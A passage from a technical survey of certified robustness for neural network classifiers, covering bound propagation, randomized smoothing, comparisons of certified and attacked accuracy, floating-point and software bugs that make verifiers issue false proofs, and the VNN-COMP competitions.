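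The same calculation works for layers of any size. Suppose a layer computes $Wz + b$, and each input $z_i$ is within $r_i$ of a centre $c_i$. Then each output differs from the matching entry of $Wc + b$ by at most the matching entry of $|W|r$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. This takes little computation, but the overestimate grows with depth. For example, suppose each layer rotates a square by 45 degrees. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is $\sqrt{2}$ times as wide as the original, and IBP treats the whole box as reachable. After eight layers the square is back in its original position, but the interval bound is 16 times too wide.

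### Linear bounds and branch-and-bound

CROWN and related verifiers get tighter bounds by keeping $x$ in the calculation. They enclose each unit between two linear functions of its input and combine these into a linear function of $x$ that never exceeds the margin. (PROVEN, the probabilistic method described earlier, starts from a function of this kind.) In the example, both units receive only positive inputs and pass them on unchanged, so the bound is $(x - 0.3) + (0.7 - x) - 0.3 = 0.1$. The $x$ terms cancel, so the verifier proves safety without cutting the range into pieces.

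Linear bounds become loose when a unit's input can have either sign. Let $x$ range from $-1$ to 1, let $h_1$ and $h_2$ both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and let the margin be $0.2 + h_1 - h_2$, which is always 0.2. A linear lower bound on the margin requires a line under $h_1$ and a line over $h_2$. The lowest line that stays over $h_2$ is $(x+1)/2$, which equals 0.5 at $x = 0$, where $h_2$ is 0. The best lower bound from such lines is $-0.3$, compared with $-0.8$ from interval bounds.

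Branch-and-bound splits such a problem into cases. If $x \ge 0$, both units pass their input on, and if $x \le 0$, both output zero. The units are linear in each case, and the lower bound is 0.2. A verifier closes a case when its lower bound is positive, stops if it finds an adversarial example, and otherwise splits the case again.

The verifier can split the range of an input, as in the four-piece example, or the sign of a unit's input, as here. Halving the range of every value in a CIFAR-10 image would produce $2^{3072}$ pieces. Splitting on units avoids this, although $k$ units of undecided sign can still require up to $2^k$ branches. PyRAT, one of the tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), splits inputs on small problems and ReLU units on larger networks. Its developers call it complete for ReLU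 networks, meaning that it reaches a yes or a no given enough time. If time runs out first, the result is "unknown".

Verifiers often use attacks as well. NNV, another tool in that competition, first samples inputs in search of a counterexample, then computes increasingly tight over-approximations and uses exact analysis last. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on graphics cards, won in 2025. It won again in July 2026 in a field of 13 tools, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). α,β-CROWN tightens its bounds with gradient ascent, the same technique PGD uses. If this search does badly, the bounds are looser than necessary but still valid.

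### The semidefinite bound of 2018

Raghunathan and colleagues developed one of the first certificates that a network could also train on. It starts from the gradient. If the attacker may change each input value by at most $\epsilon$, then for every allowed $\tilde x$

$$m(\tilde x) \;\ge\; m(x) - \epsilon \max_{z \in S(x)} \|\nabla m(z)\|_1,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values. FGSM uses only the gradient at $x$, which can be much smaller than the gradient elsewhere in the ball. The inequality uses the largest gradient anywhere in it, which is hard to find.

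In a network with one hidden layer, the input affects the gradient only through the slopes of the hidden units, which for ReLU are 0 or 1. Raghunathan and colleagues let the attacker choose any slopes between 0 and 1, including combinations that no input produces. In the example with $x$ between 0.4 and 0.6, both slopes are 1 and the gradient is zero, but this stronger attacker can set one slope to 1 and the other to 0, which gives a gradient of size 1. The margin at the midpoint is 0.1, and the attacker can move $x$ by 0.1, so the lower bound on the margin is $0.1 - 0.1 \times 1 = 0$. This is better than the interval bound but still does not prove robustness.

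For a network of realistic size, even finding the worst slopes is too hard. The problem resembles MAXCUT, the NP-hard task of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore enlarge the attacker's options again. The quantity to maximize depends on products $y_i y_j$ of the attacker's choices. They replace the table of these products with any positive semidefinite matrix (a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues) whose diagonal entries are at most 1. These matrices include every table of products the attacker could produce, so the new maximum cannot be smaller than the original. Semidefinite programming can compute it efficiently.

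The program depends on the weights but not on the image, so solving it once for each pair of labels is enough for the whole test set. Any feasible solution of its dual problem gives a valid bound, even if it is far from optimal, so training can keep the certificate up to date without solving the program at each step. The digit classifier with a proven error of at most 35% under attack had an error of 4.2% without an attack.

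Raghunathan and colleagues also give a reason to train on an upper bound instead of on attacks. Adversarial training minimizes the loss that an attack finds. This loss can be low just because the attack fails, so training may drift towards networks on which the attack works badly. An upper bound is too high when the certificate is loose, so minimizing it tends to steer training away from networks with loose certificates.

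The tightest bounds are not the best ones to train on. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report that training on linear bounds consistently gives worse networks than training on the looser IBP bounds. They cite an explanation by Jovanović and others that tighter bounds make the training objective discontinuous and hard to optimize. The best current methods mix an IBP loss with an adversarial loss. The mixture is not a valid bound, but it doesn't need to be, because a verifier checks the trained network separately.

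### Randomised smoothing

The certificates so far require the verifier to follow the calculation inside the network, which is difficult for large ones. Randomised smoothing treats the network $f$ as a black box and builds a new classifier $g$ around it. Given an input $x$, $g$ returns the label that $f$ outputs most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ disturbs $x$. Suppose that $f$ returns this label with a probability of at least $p > 0.5$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that no change with an $\ell_2$ length below

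$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the label that $g$ returns. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16.

This proof also strengthens the attacker, who gets to choose the network as well as the change. The only restriction is that the network must return the top label for a share $p$ of the noisy copies of $x$. The worst such network has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change $\delta$, and on noisy copies of the altered input it returns the label with probability

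$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example, a change of length 0.5 lowers the probability from 99% to 91%, and a change of length 1 lowers it to 63%. At 1.16 it reaches 50%, and the label can lose the vote. An actual network is probably not this bad, so $g$ may be robust well beyond $R$. But Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from $p$ alone, because the worst network satisfies all the proof's assumptions.

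Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the certification program estimates it by sampling. It uses 100 noisy copies to pick the likely top class and 100,000 fresh ones to count how often the classifier chooses that class. The formula uses a lower confidence bound on $p$ instead of the observed share. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the bound at 99.9% confidence is 0.989 and the radius is 1.15. With only 100 copies, 99 of which agree, the bound is 0.911 and the radius falls to 0.67. Even when all 100,000 copies agree, the radius cannot exceed $3.81\sigma$.

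The 99.9% confidence level refers to the random draws of noise, not to the attacker. In at most one run in 1,000, the program will certify a radius within which $g$ can change its answer. For a test set of 10,000 images, that allows up to ten wrong certificates on average. Cohen and colleagues calculated a lower bound on certified accuracy that accounts for these errors, and it was almost the same as the uncorrected figure.

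The guarantee applies only to $g$, and $f$ on its own may be as vulnerable as any other network. Anyone relying on the certificate must therefore take a vote for every query. In the ImageNet experiments at $\sigma = 0.25$, a vote among 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds, compared with 110 seconds for a certificate. To limit the risk of naming the wrong winner, the prediction program abstains when the vote is close. It abstained on 12% of the images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this by moving an image to a point inside the certified radius where the vote is nearly tied, so that the program often abstains even though the true winner is unchanged.

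More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise, as the ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues show:

| $\ell_2$ radius | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy | Best $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

An attacker with a budget of 1.0 could change 1,000 pixel values by 8 steps each on the 0 to 255 scale.

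$\sigma$ can be chosen for each image only if the proof accounts for the attacker's altered image getting a different $\sigma$ from the original. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) does this by smoothing the choice of $\sigma$ too. One smoothed network picks the noise level and certifies a radius within which its choice stays the same. Another classifies the image at that noise level and certifies a radius within which the label stays the same. The smaller radius is valid for the whole system. Either certificate could be wrong, so the method splits the total allowed error probability equally between them. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy was higher than that of earlier methods with adjustable noise, by a relative 15.6% at a radius of 0.5 and 20.0% at 0.75. Each prediction took about 60% more computation than with ordinary smoothing.

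### Certified and attacked accuracy for the same networks

Melis and colleagues report attacked accuracy from AutoAttack and certified accuracy from α,β-CROWN for networks they trained in 2026 with AD-CERT. This method first trains a teacher network adversarially. It then trains a student network of the same design to match the teacher's output while under attack, and adds an IBP loss to make the student easier to verify. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

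| Dataset and $\ell_\infty$ limit | Student, no attack | Student, AutoAttack | Student, certified | Teacher, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% | 98.97% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% | 93.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 72.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 41.99% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% | 33.16% |

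For the CIFAR-10 student at 2/255, the two figures differ by 3.31 percentage points, which is 331 of the 10,000 test images. AutoAttack may have missed adversarial examples for some of these undecided images. Others may be safe, but the verifier could not prove it because its bounds were too loose or its time limit was too short. Sampling error cannot explain the gap, since both figures were computed on the same images.

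The gap is much wider for the teachers, which had no certified training. Melis and colleagues put the teachers' certified accuracy at approximately zero because α,β-CROWN verified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. If those ten images were a random sample, the result would be compatible with a true certified accuracy of up to 26% at 95% confidence. Even a certified accuracy of exactly zero would not show that the teachers are fragile, because the verifier can fail to certify images on which a network is robust. Stronger attacks have rarely lowered AutoAttack's figures for adversarially trained networks by much, so the verifier's limitations probably explain most of the teachers' gap, though nobody has proved this for these networks.

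Training choices that make a network harder to verify can also cause part of the gap between its accuracy under attack and its certified accuracy. As Melis and colleagues gradually reduced the weight of the IBP loss on TinyImageNet, accuracy under AutoAttack rose throughout, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply.

Two networks can be ranked when one's certified accuracy is higher than the other's accuracy under attack. On MNIST at a limit of 0.3, the student is provably correct on 93.98% of the images, while AutoAttack reduces the teacher's accuracy to 93.83%. The student is therefore more robust on this test set, and no future attack can reverse the order. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the student's robust accuracy is between 35.84% and 36.69%, and the teacher's is at most 41.99%, so either could be more robust.

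Melis and colleagues also retrained a competing method, CC-Dist, with the same teachers and verifier. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it had 69.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 59.80% certified accuracy, compared with 68.38% and 65.20% for AD-CERT in that test. The two measures rank the methods in opposite orders. Each network's true robust accuracy lies between its two figures, and AD-CERT's range falls inside CC-Dist's, so the results don't show which network is more robust. The original CC-Dist network had a higher certified accuracy than the retrained one, 64.60%, possibly because it had a different teacher.

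### Comparisons between different networks

The best certified figure and the best attacked figure are often compared, but they belong to different networks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the highest certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list is 40.39%, for SortNet, a network with a built-in Lipschitz bound. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, the 2026 paper on CC-Dist, likewise calls Lipschitz-based methods the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" at this limit. The top RobustBench entry of 2021 had 66.58% accuracy under AutoAttack. Loose proofs cannot be assumed to explain the whole 26-point difference, because networks built or trained for certification also tend to be less accurate in general. For example, the AD-CERT student's accuracy on unmodified images at 8/255 is almost 20 points lower than its teacher's. Part of the difference may also arise because the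 RobustBench figure is only an upper bound on that network's robust accuracy.

Certified and attacked accuracy may not measure the same thing, even for a single classifier. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares the two for a smoothed classifier that detects malicious network traffic. They differ by up to 30 points, which the paper takes as a sign that the confidence bound is conservative with only 200 noisy copies. This explains part of the gap. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and a radius of 0.15, a true vote share of 73% would be enough if it were known exactly, but with 200 copies the observed share must be about 82% to certify at 99.9% confidence.

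However, the attack was also weak, because it used only adversarial examples made on a different kind of model. A better attack might have lowered attacked accuracy and narrowed the gap. The paper also calculates attacked accuracy only over inputs that the classifier gets right without an attack. If certified accuracy is a share of all inputs, as is usual, ordinary errors widen the gap too. And the attack had an $\ell_\infty$ limit while the certificate has an $\ell_2$ limit, so the two figures bound different quantities. Using a larger number of noisy copies would show how much the sample size matters, and attacking the smoothed classifier itself would test whether a stronger attack narrows the gap.

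An effective attack on a smoothed classifier is not easy to design. Cohen and colleagues ran PGD on their smoothed ImageNet classifier, averaging the gradient over 1,000 noisy copies of the input at each of 20 steps. They point out that this attack maximizes the average training loss, while an attacker needs another label to win the vote. As with randomized ensembles, an attack that follows the average loss can miss input changes that would succeed, so its failure beyond the certified radius doesn't show that the classifier is robust there.

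### Full-size ImageNet

Verifiers that track every unit have not scaled to full-size ImageNet. Certified results there come from smoothing and from networks with small Lipschitz constants. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds a network almost entirely from operations that preserve $\ell_2$ distances, such as rotations of the features and shifts of the image. No operation increases the distance between two inputs, so the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 at any depth. Dividing the margin by a known constant then gives a certified radius without sampling or a confidence level.

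Their main tables report certified accuracy and accuracy without an attack, but not accuracy under attack. The figures still bound robust accuracy on both sides, because leaving the image alone is one of the attacker's strategies:

| Dataset and $\ell_2$ limit | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 81.7% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 108/255 | 55.8% | 92.7% |
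| ImageNet, 36/255 | 41.2% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet, 1 | 22.4% | 41.0% |

The CIFAR-10 network has 512 million parameters, and its training data included images from a diffusion model. The ImageNet networks have two billion parameters. A real attack on any of these networks could only lower the right-hand figure.

The 81.7% and SortNet's 40.39% are hard to compare because the limits differ so much. Under an $\ell_2$ limit of 36/255, an attacker who changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image equally can change each by about two thirds of a step on the 0 to 255 scale. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, an attacker can change every value by 8 steps, which gives a change with an $\ell_2$ length of 1.74, about twelve times the $\ell_2$ limit.

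At an $\ell_2$ limit of 1 on ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues had already reached 37% certified accuracy with smoothing in 2019, compared with 22.4% for the network of Hu and colleagues. They tested a sample of 500 images, so their figure has a margin of error of about 4 points, too small to account for the difference. Smoothing has since improved by using diffusion models to remove the added noise before classification. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) presents a certificate that takes 9 to 12 times less computing time than these diffusion-based methods, but reports that the diffusion-based methods still certify more on ImageNet.

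## Can a certificate be wrong?

The theorem behind a certificate can be correct and the certificate still false, because a computer program has to apply the theorem. A verifier is sound if it never declares a network safe when a counterexample exists. Developers usually prove this for the method as they wrote it on paper. The program may contain a mistake, and even without one it usually computes with rounded numbers, which the proof ignores. (Randomised smoothing also permits a small share of wrong certificates by design, but it states that share in advance.)

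Certified accuracy is then no longer a lower bound on robust accuracy. An evaluator will notice the problem if an attack succeeds on a certified image, but not if the attack also misses the adversarial example.

### Proofs about real numbers

Neural networks commonly run in single-precision floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits and rounds after every operation. The smallest number above 1 that this format can store is about $1 + 1.2 \times 10^{-7}$. Suppose a network computes the score of "cat" by adding $1$, $5 \times 10^{-8}$, $5 \times 10^{-8}$ and $-1$, and always gives "dog" a score of $4 \times 10^{-8}$. In exact arithmetic, "cat" scores $10^{-7}$ and wins. A computer that adds from left to right rounds the sum back to 1 after adding each small number, so "cat" scores 0 and "dog" wins. A computer that adds the two small numbers first gets a score of about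 $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ for "cat", and "cat" wins.

A proof that "cat" wins therefore holds for the network as a mathematical function and for one program that computes it, but not for another. Rounding errors are usually far too small compared with the margin to change the predicted class, but an attacker can search for inputs where the margin is almost zero.

### Attacks on two verifiers

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, carried out such a search against MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. They trained two small networks on attacked images. MIPVerify certified the MNIST network on 94.63% of the images at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.1 and the CIFAR-10 network on 44.73% at 2/255. The attack has three steps:

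1. Darken a certified image until the verifier still certifies it but rejects a version that is darker by a factor of about one part in ten million. The smallest margin in the allowed set is now barely positive.
2. Raise the margin that the verifier has to prove until the proof fails. The verifier then returns the allowed input with almost the smallest margin.
3. Add random changes of at most $2 \times 10^{-7}$ per pixel to small patches of this input, and keep those that lower the margin when the network actually runs.

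The last step works because tiny changes to the input shift the rounding errors almost at random. In an example that Jia and Rinard examined, every ReLU unit's input kept its sign, so rounding, not the ReLUs' nonlinearity, caused the jumps in the scores.

They tested 32 images per dataset with five ways of computing a convolution, the operation that slides a small filter over an image. The table shows for how many images they found an adversarial example even though MIPVerify had certified that none existed.

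| Convolution method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. Of these successes, 32 used the Winograd method, which is faster but rounds less accurately. Jia and Rinard deliberately brought every image to the edge of what the verifier would accept, so these results don't show how often certificates fail for ordinary test images. Some attacks failed because the verifier ran out of time before the margin was small enough, so a faster verifier might have helped the attacker.

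CROWN, which uses linear bounds, was harder to fool. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds are too loose to prove safety so close to the edge. An attacker who supplies the network can get around this looseness. This is realistic because a company might use a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from somebody it doesn't trust.

Jia and Rinard built a network with two scores. The first comes from a unit that is barely inactive in exact arithmetic, so it outputs exactly 0 for every allowed input. The second is always $10^{-7}$. CROWN proves that the unit stays at 0 and so certifies that the second label always wins. When the network runs, rounding can lift the unit above $10^{-7}$ and change the label. They found such inputs for all five convolution methods. The verifier misses them because it saves time by merging several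 layers into one matrix, which rounds differently from the original layers. Multiplying the scores by a total of ten million over several layers would bring them to an ordinary size.

### Remedies for rounding errors

One could allow for rounding error by verifying a network at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and claiming robustness only at 0.09999. Jia and Rinard reject this because nobody has proved that the margin is large enough, and a network can magnify rounding errors.

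Interval arithmetic with controlled rounding gives a real guarantee. The verifier keeps a lower and an upper limit for every number, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up. In the cat example, adding from left to right gives a final interval from 0 to about $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$. The score of "dog" lies inside this interval, so the verifier does not issue a certificate. Some verifiers already worked this way in 2020.

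The limits hold only for the calculation the verifier followed. Switching to the Winograd method, or to a chip that keeps fewer digits, may produce larger errors. Jia and Rinard therefore ask developers to state which implementations a certificate covers. PyRAT's developers claim that their verifier is floating-point sound when it runs on an ordinary processor.

A solver could avoid rounding by computing with fractions. It would probably be slow, and its proofs would apply only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic. Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that supported exact arithmetic.

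Quantisation changes the network instead. The designer allows only multiples of $s_0$ as unit outputs and multiples of $s_1$ as weights, so every exact sum of products is a multiple of $s_0 s_1$. If the rounding error is at most $E$ and

$$s_0 s_1 > 2E,$$

then rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact one. With a spacing of 0.001 and an error of at most 0.0004, for example, a computed value of 0.2373 can only stand for 0.237. All implementations then agree with the verifier. The price is a coarser network, and in 2020 researchers had studied robust training much less for such networks than for ordinary ones.

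### Hidden counterexamples in SoundnessBench

Programming errors can do more damage than rounding, but they are hard to catch. Many verifiers begin with an attack and stop if it succeeds, so a problem with an easy counterexample never tests the proof procedure. When attacks fail on a hard problem, usually nobody knows the right answer. At the 2023 verification competition, the verifier Marabou reported that it had proved every property in a set of vision transformers, a type of image network. No competitor found a counterexample. The results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver.

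Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) made test problems with known answers in *SoundnessBench*. They trained 26 small networks of nine designs on random data with two labels and 10 to 75 input values. For each network, they picked ten inputs and planted a counterexample for each near a corner of its allowed set, changing every value by 98% to 100% of the limit. They left ten more inputs without a planted counterexample so that developers could not assume every property was false.

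Training had to make the network misclassify the planted points while correctly classifying any other inputs an attack might reach. The loss rewarded a wrong label at a planted point only until its lead reached 0.01, because a larger lead makes the point easier to find. A second part of the loss trained the network against PGD, using the attacked inputs from the last 300 rounds of training. When Zhou and colleagues used only the latest round, they got no hidden counterexamples in any of the four settings they tried.

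Zhou and colleagues then attacked every network with AutoAttack and with PGD at 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps. They discarded each planted input for which either attack found an adversarial example, which left 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples. PGD had taken up to five million steps per input, in a space with at most a tenth as many dimensions as a digit image. The result proves that a very thorough search can miss adversarial examples that exist. It does not indicate how often PGD misses them in ordinary networks, because these networks had been trained to defeat PGD.

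The planted points lie in thin pockets. Zhou and colleagues measured the $\ell_\infty$ distance from each planted point to the nearest correctly classified input on two of the networks. The average was 0.00026 for a network with average pooling and an attack limit of 0.5, and 0.00073 for a transformer with a limit of 0.2. They used PGD for this too, so the true distances can be smaller but not larger. If a pocket were a cube reaching 0.00026 in every direction, it would fill about $10^{-82}$ of the pooling network's 25-dimensional allowed set.

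### False proofs by three verifiers

Zhou and colleagues gave four verifiers 100 seconds per problem. Any proof on an input with a hidden counterexample is false. The table counts these false proofs for the networks where any occurred, with the number of hidden counterexamples in brackets. "Pooling" means average pooling, and tanh is a smooth alternative to ReLU.

| Verifier | Pooling, limit 0.2 (1) | Pooling, limit 0.5 (9) | Tanh (10) | Transformers (20) |
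|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on units | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on units | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 0 | 0 | 10 | 19 |

On the nine inputs in the second column, AutoAttack and PGD found no adversarial examples, so accuracy under attack was 100%. α,β-CROWN certified all nine when it split on units, so certified accuracy was also 100%. An evaluator would have reported robust accuracy on these inputs as exactly 100%, when it was 0%. The certified figure was false as a lower bound, although the attack figure was still a valid, if useless, upper bound.

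Both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT compute their bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which contained the mistake. Average pooling replaces each small window of an image with its average and then moves the window along. The library computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width, with no overlaps or gaps. When a network moved the window by a different distance, the library returned wrong bounds without warning. The library's developers used the test cases to fix the bug, and both verifiers adopted the fix. Marabou's developers suspected its connection to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, but the cause remains unknown.

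PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou produced no false proofs. But neither proved anything on the ordinary inputs of the pooling and tanh networks, and neither could process the transformers, so the absence of false proofs on these networks is little evidence that the verifiers are sound.

Passing the whole benchmark would also be weak evidence of soundness. Zhou and colleagues deliberately put errors into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and tested them on four of the benchmark's networks. In one experiment, they shrank the input range and the bounds inside the network by a chosen fraction. No false proof appeared until that fraction reached between 26% and 50%, depending on the network and verifier. In another, the verifier discarded a share of the new cases at each split, and no false proof appeared until that share reached 38% to 45%. They present these results as a success for the benchmark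 because it exposed large errors, but a verifier that shrank the input range and bounds by a fifth would have passed, since its bounds would still have been too loose to prove anything false.

### Penalties at VNN-COMP 2026

The annual verification competition gives 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gives nothing for an unanswered problem, and deducts 150 points for a wrong answer. If the organisers knew every right answer, guessing would raise a tool's expected score only if its guesses were right more than 15 times out of 16. They usually don't know, so a false proof earns 10 points unless another tool finds a counterexample.

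Much therefore depends on what counts as a counterexample. In earlier years the organisers accepted inputs that broke the rules by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that one tool could then correctly prove the original property while another correctly refuted a slightly relaxed one. In 2026 the input had to lie exactly inside the allowed set. The organisers ran the network on it with a fixed version of one program and checked the outputs. If the outputs violated the property outright, the counterexample was correct, and any tool that had claimed a proof got the penalty. If they fell short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still got its points, but no other tool lost any.

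The reference program also rounds its numbers, so its result decides the score but doesn't establish whether the verifier's claim is true. An adversarial example that works only with the Winograd method on a graphics card could fail in the reference program, even though the claim would be false for anyone who uses that method.

Eight of the 13 tools received penalties in the main part of the competition:

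| Tool | Wrong results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

These counts don't measure false proofs alone, because a tool that correctly reports a vulnerability gets the same penalty if its counterexample is missing or invalid. Agate's developer, who describes the tool as an early implementation, blames a last-minute bug in the step that writes out counterexamples. The figures fit this explanation. On a set of sentence-classification problems, Agate received 661 penalties, and the best tools found counterexamples for 662 of the problems. The organisers accepted 254 of Agate's proofs but none of its counterexamples.

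NeuralSAT received 86 of its 94 penalties on the same sentence problems and the other eight on a new set of two networks with hidden counterexamples. The winner, α,β-CROWN, received its only penalty on that new set. The totals for the set count false proofs and faulty counterexamples together. In the main part, α,β-CROWN had 1,982 accepted proofs and 1,182 accepted counterexamples.

### Agreement between tools

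Verifiers that share a library can make the same mistake, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the library's calculations are correct. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT agreed on false proofs because both relied on auto_LiRPA. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that entered the competition in 2026, also builds on auto_LiRPA, and several competitors use Gurobi.

A lack of disagreement is even weaker evidence. SobolBox samples inputs, improves the most extreme ones by optimisation and reports that the network is safe if none of them violates the property. This is a limited attack search presented as a proof, and its developer acknowledges that such answers are unsound. The organisers still credited it with 204 proofs. On a set of image-generating networks, they credited it with nine, one more than any other tool, and penalised it for two other answers.

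The transformers from 2023 were in the competition again. ACT claimed to prove all 200 properties and received full marks, while the winner proved 123. No tool found a counterexample, and ACT's claims looked as good as Marabou's claims about transformers had in 2023. ACT may be right about all 200, but the competition could not have shown otherwise, because the set's designers had removed most images on which attacks succeed.

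Problems with known answers are a better test. One set in the competition encodes 100 logical formulas as networks. Half the formulas have a solution and the rest do not, so the designer knows which properties are false. CORA received its only penalty on this set, and SuperSimple received all 14 of its penalties there. Ladner and colleagues plan to explore using known answers directly for scoring.

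A developer can also run the network on sample inputs and check that every unit's value lies within the computed bounds, as ACT does. A value outside them proves that something is wrong, but even if every value lies inside, the bounds may still be false for an input that nobody sampled.

### Proofs that another program can check

Unlike a counterexample, a verdict of "safe" normally comes with nothing to check. A proof-producing verifier also records the steps of its proof so that a separate, much simpler program can check them.

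The small network used earlier to explain interval bounds shows what such a record might contain. Over the allowed range, its two hidden units compute $h_1 = x - 0.3$ and $h_2 = 0.7 - x$, which always add up to 0.4. A margin of zero or less would contradict this, because it requires a sum of at most 0.3. The record lists the two equations and the number to multiply each by before adding them, which is 1 for both. The check does not depend on how the verifier found these numbers, and the checker can do the sum in exact fractions.

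For branch-and-bound, the record must also list the cases. The checker confirms that they cover the whole allowed set and that each one leads to a contradiction. It would catch a verifier that had discarded even one case, and it would catch the pooling bug if it derived the equations from the network instead of copying them from the verifier. Users could then rely on a proof without trusting the program that found it. This would be useful for a tool such as Vibecheck, which its developers wrote with an AI coding assistant over two months and which came second in 2026 without a penalty.

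According to Zhou and colleagues, each existing proof-producing method works only with a particular verifier, so it cannot test the others. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs from every competitor as a longer-term goal. A checked proof about exact arithmetic would still not cover rounding in the running network. To cover it, the record would also have to bound the rounding errors, which depend on the software and hardware that run the network.

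## What happens when the real attacker leaves the allowed set?

Robustness bounds from attacks or certificates apply only to inputs in $S(x)$. If an attacker submits an input outside $S(x)$, a correct bound stays correct but gives no information about what the classifier will do. A stronger attack or a faster verifier would not help, because it would still examine only inputs in $S(x)$.

An attacker can easily leave the usual allowed sets. Moving a handwritten digit one pixel to the right turns some pixels at the edges of the strokes from black to white, which makes the $\ell_\infty$ distance close to 1, while the usual limit for MNIST is 0.3 or less. A sticker that covers 5 by 5 pixels of a CIFAR-10 photograph changes at most 75 of the 3,072 values, but it can change each by the full range. The change can have an $\ell_2$ length of up to 8.7, about five times the largest $\ell_2$ length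 possible under an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255. The survey *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) lists printed patches and stickers among the most widely used physical attacks on vision models.

### Carrying robustness over to other changes

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on $\ell_\infty$ attacks with a limit of 4/255, and it had 71.0% accuracy under such attacks. Accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could choose, for each image, between an $\ell_\infty$ change and an $\ell_1$ change, in which the absolute changes to all values sum to at most about 7.8. It fell to 8.7% when the second option was instead a rotation of up to 30 degrees with a shift of up to 3 pixels. Robustness carried over better from $\ell_1$ to $\ell_\infty$ attacks. A network trained on $\ell_1$ attacks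 had 53.4% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks and 53.1% when the attacker could choose between the two.

For some data, no classifier can resist both $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Suppose an input has one strong feature, which usually equals the label ($1$ or $-1$), and 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 for positive examples and $-0.03$ for negative ones, and a variance of 1. An $\ell_1$ attacker with a limit of 2 can flip the strong feature of a positive example. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with a limit of 0.06 can shift all the weak features of a negative example by 0.06. Both attacks produce inputs whose strong feature is usually $-1$ and whose weak features have a mean of 0.03. The two groups have the same distribution but different correct labels, so the classifier's error rates on them add up to at least 100%. The same argument works with the labels exchanged, so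 the error averaged over the two attackers is at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer. Without an attacker, the weak features alone would give about 99.9% accuracy.

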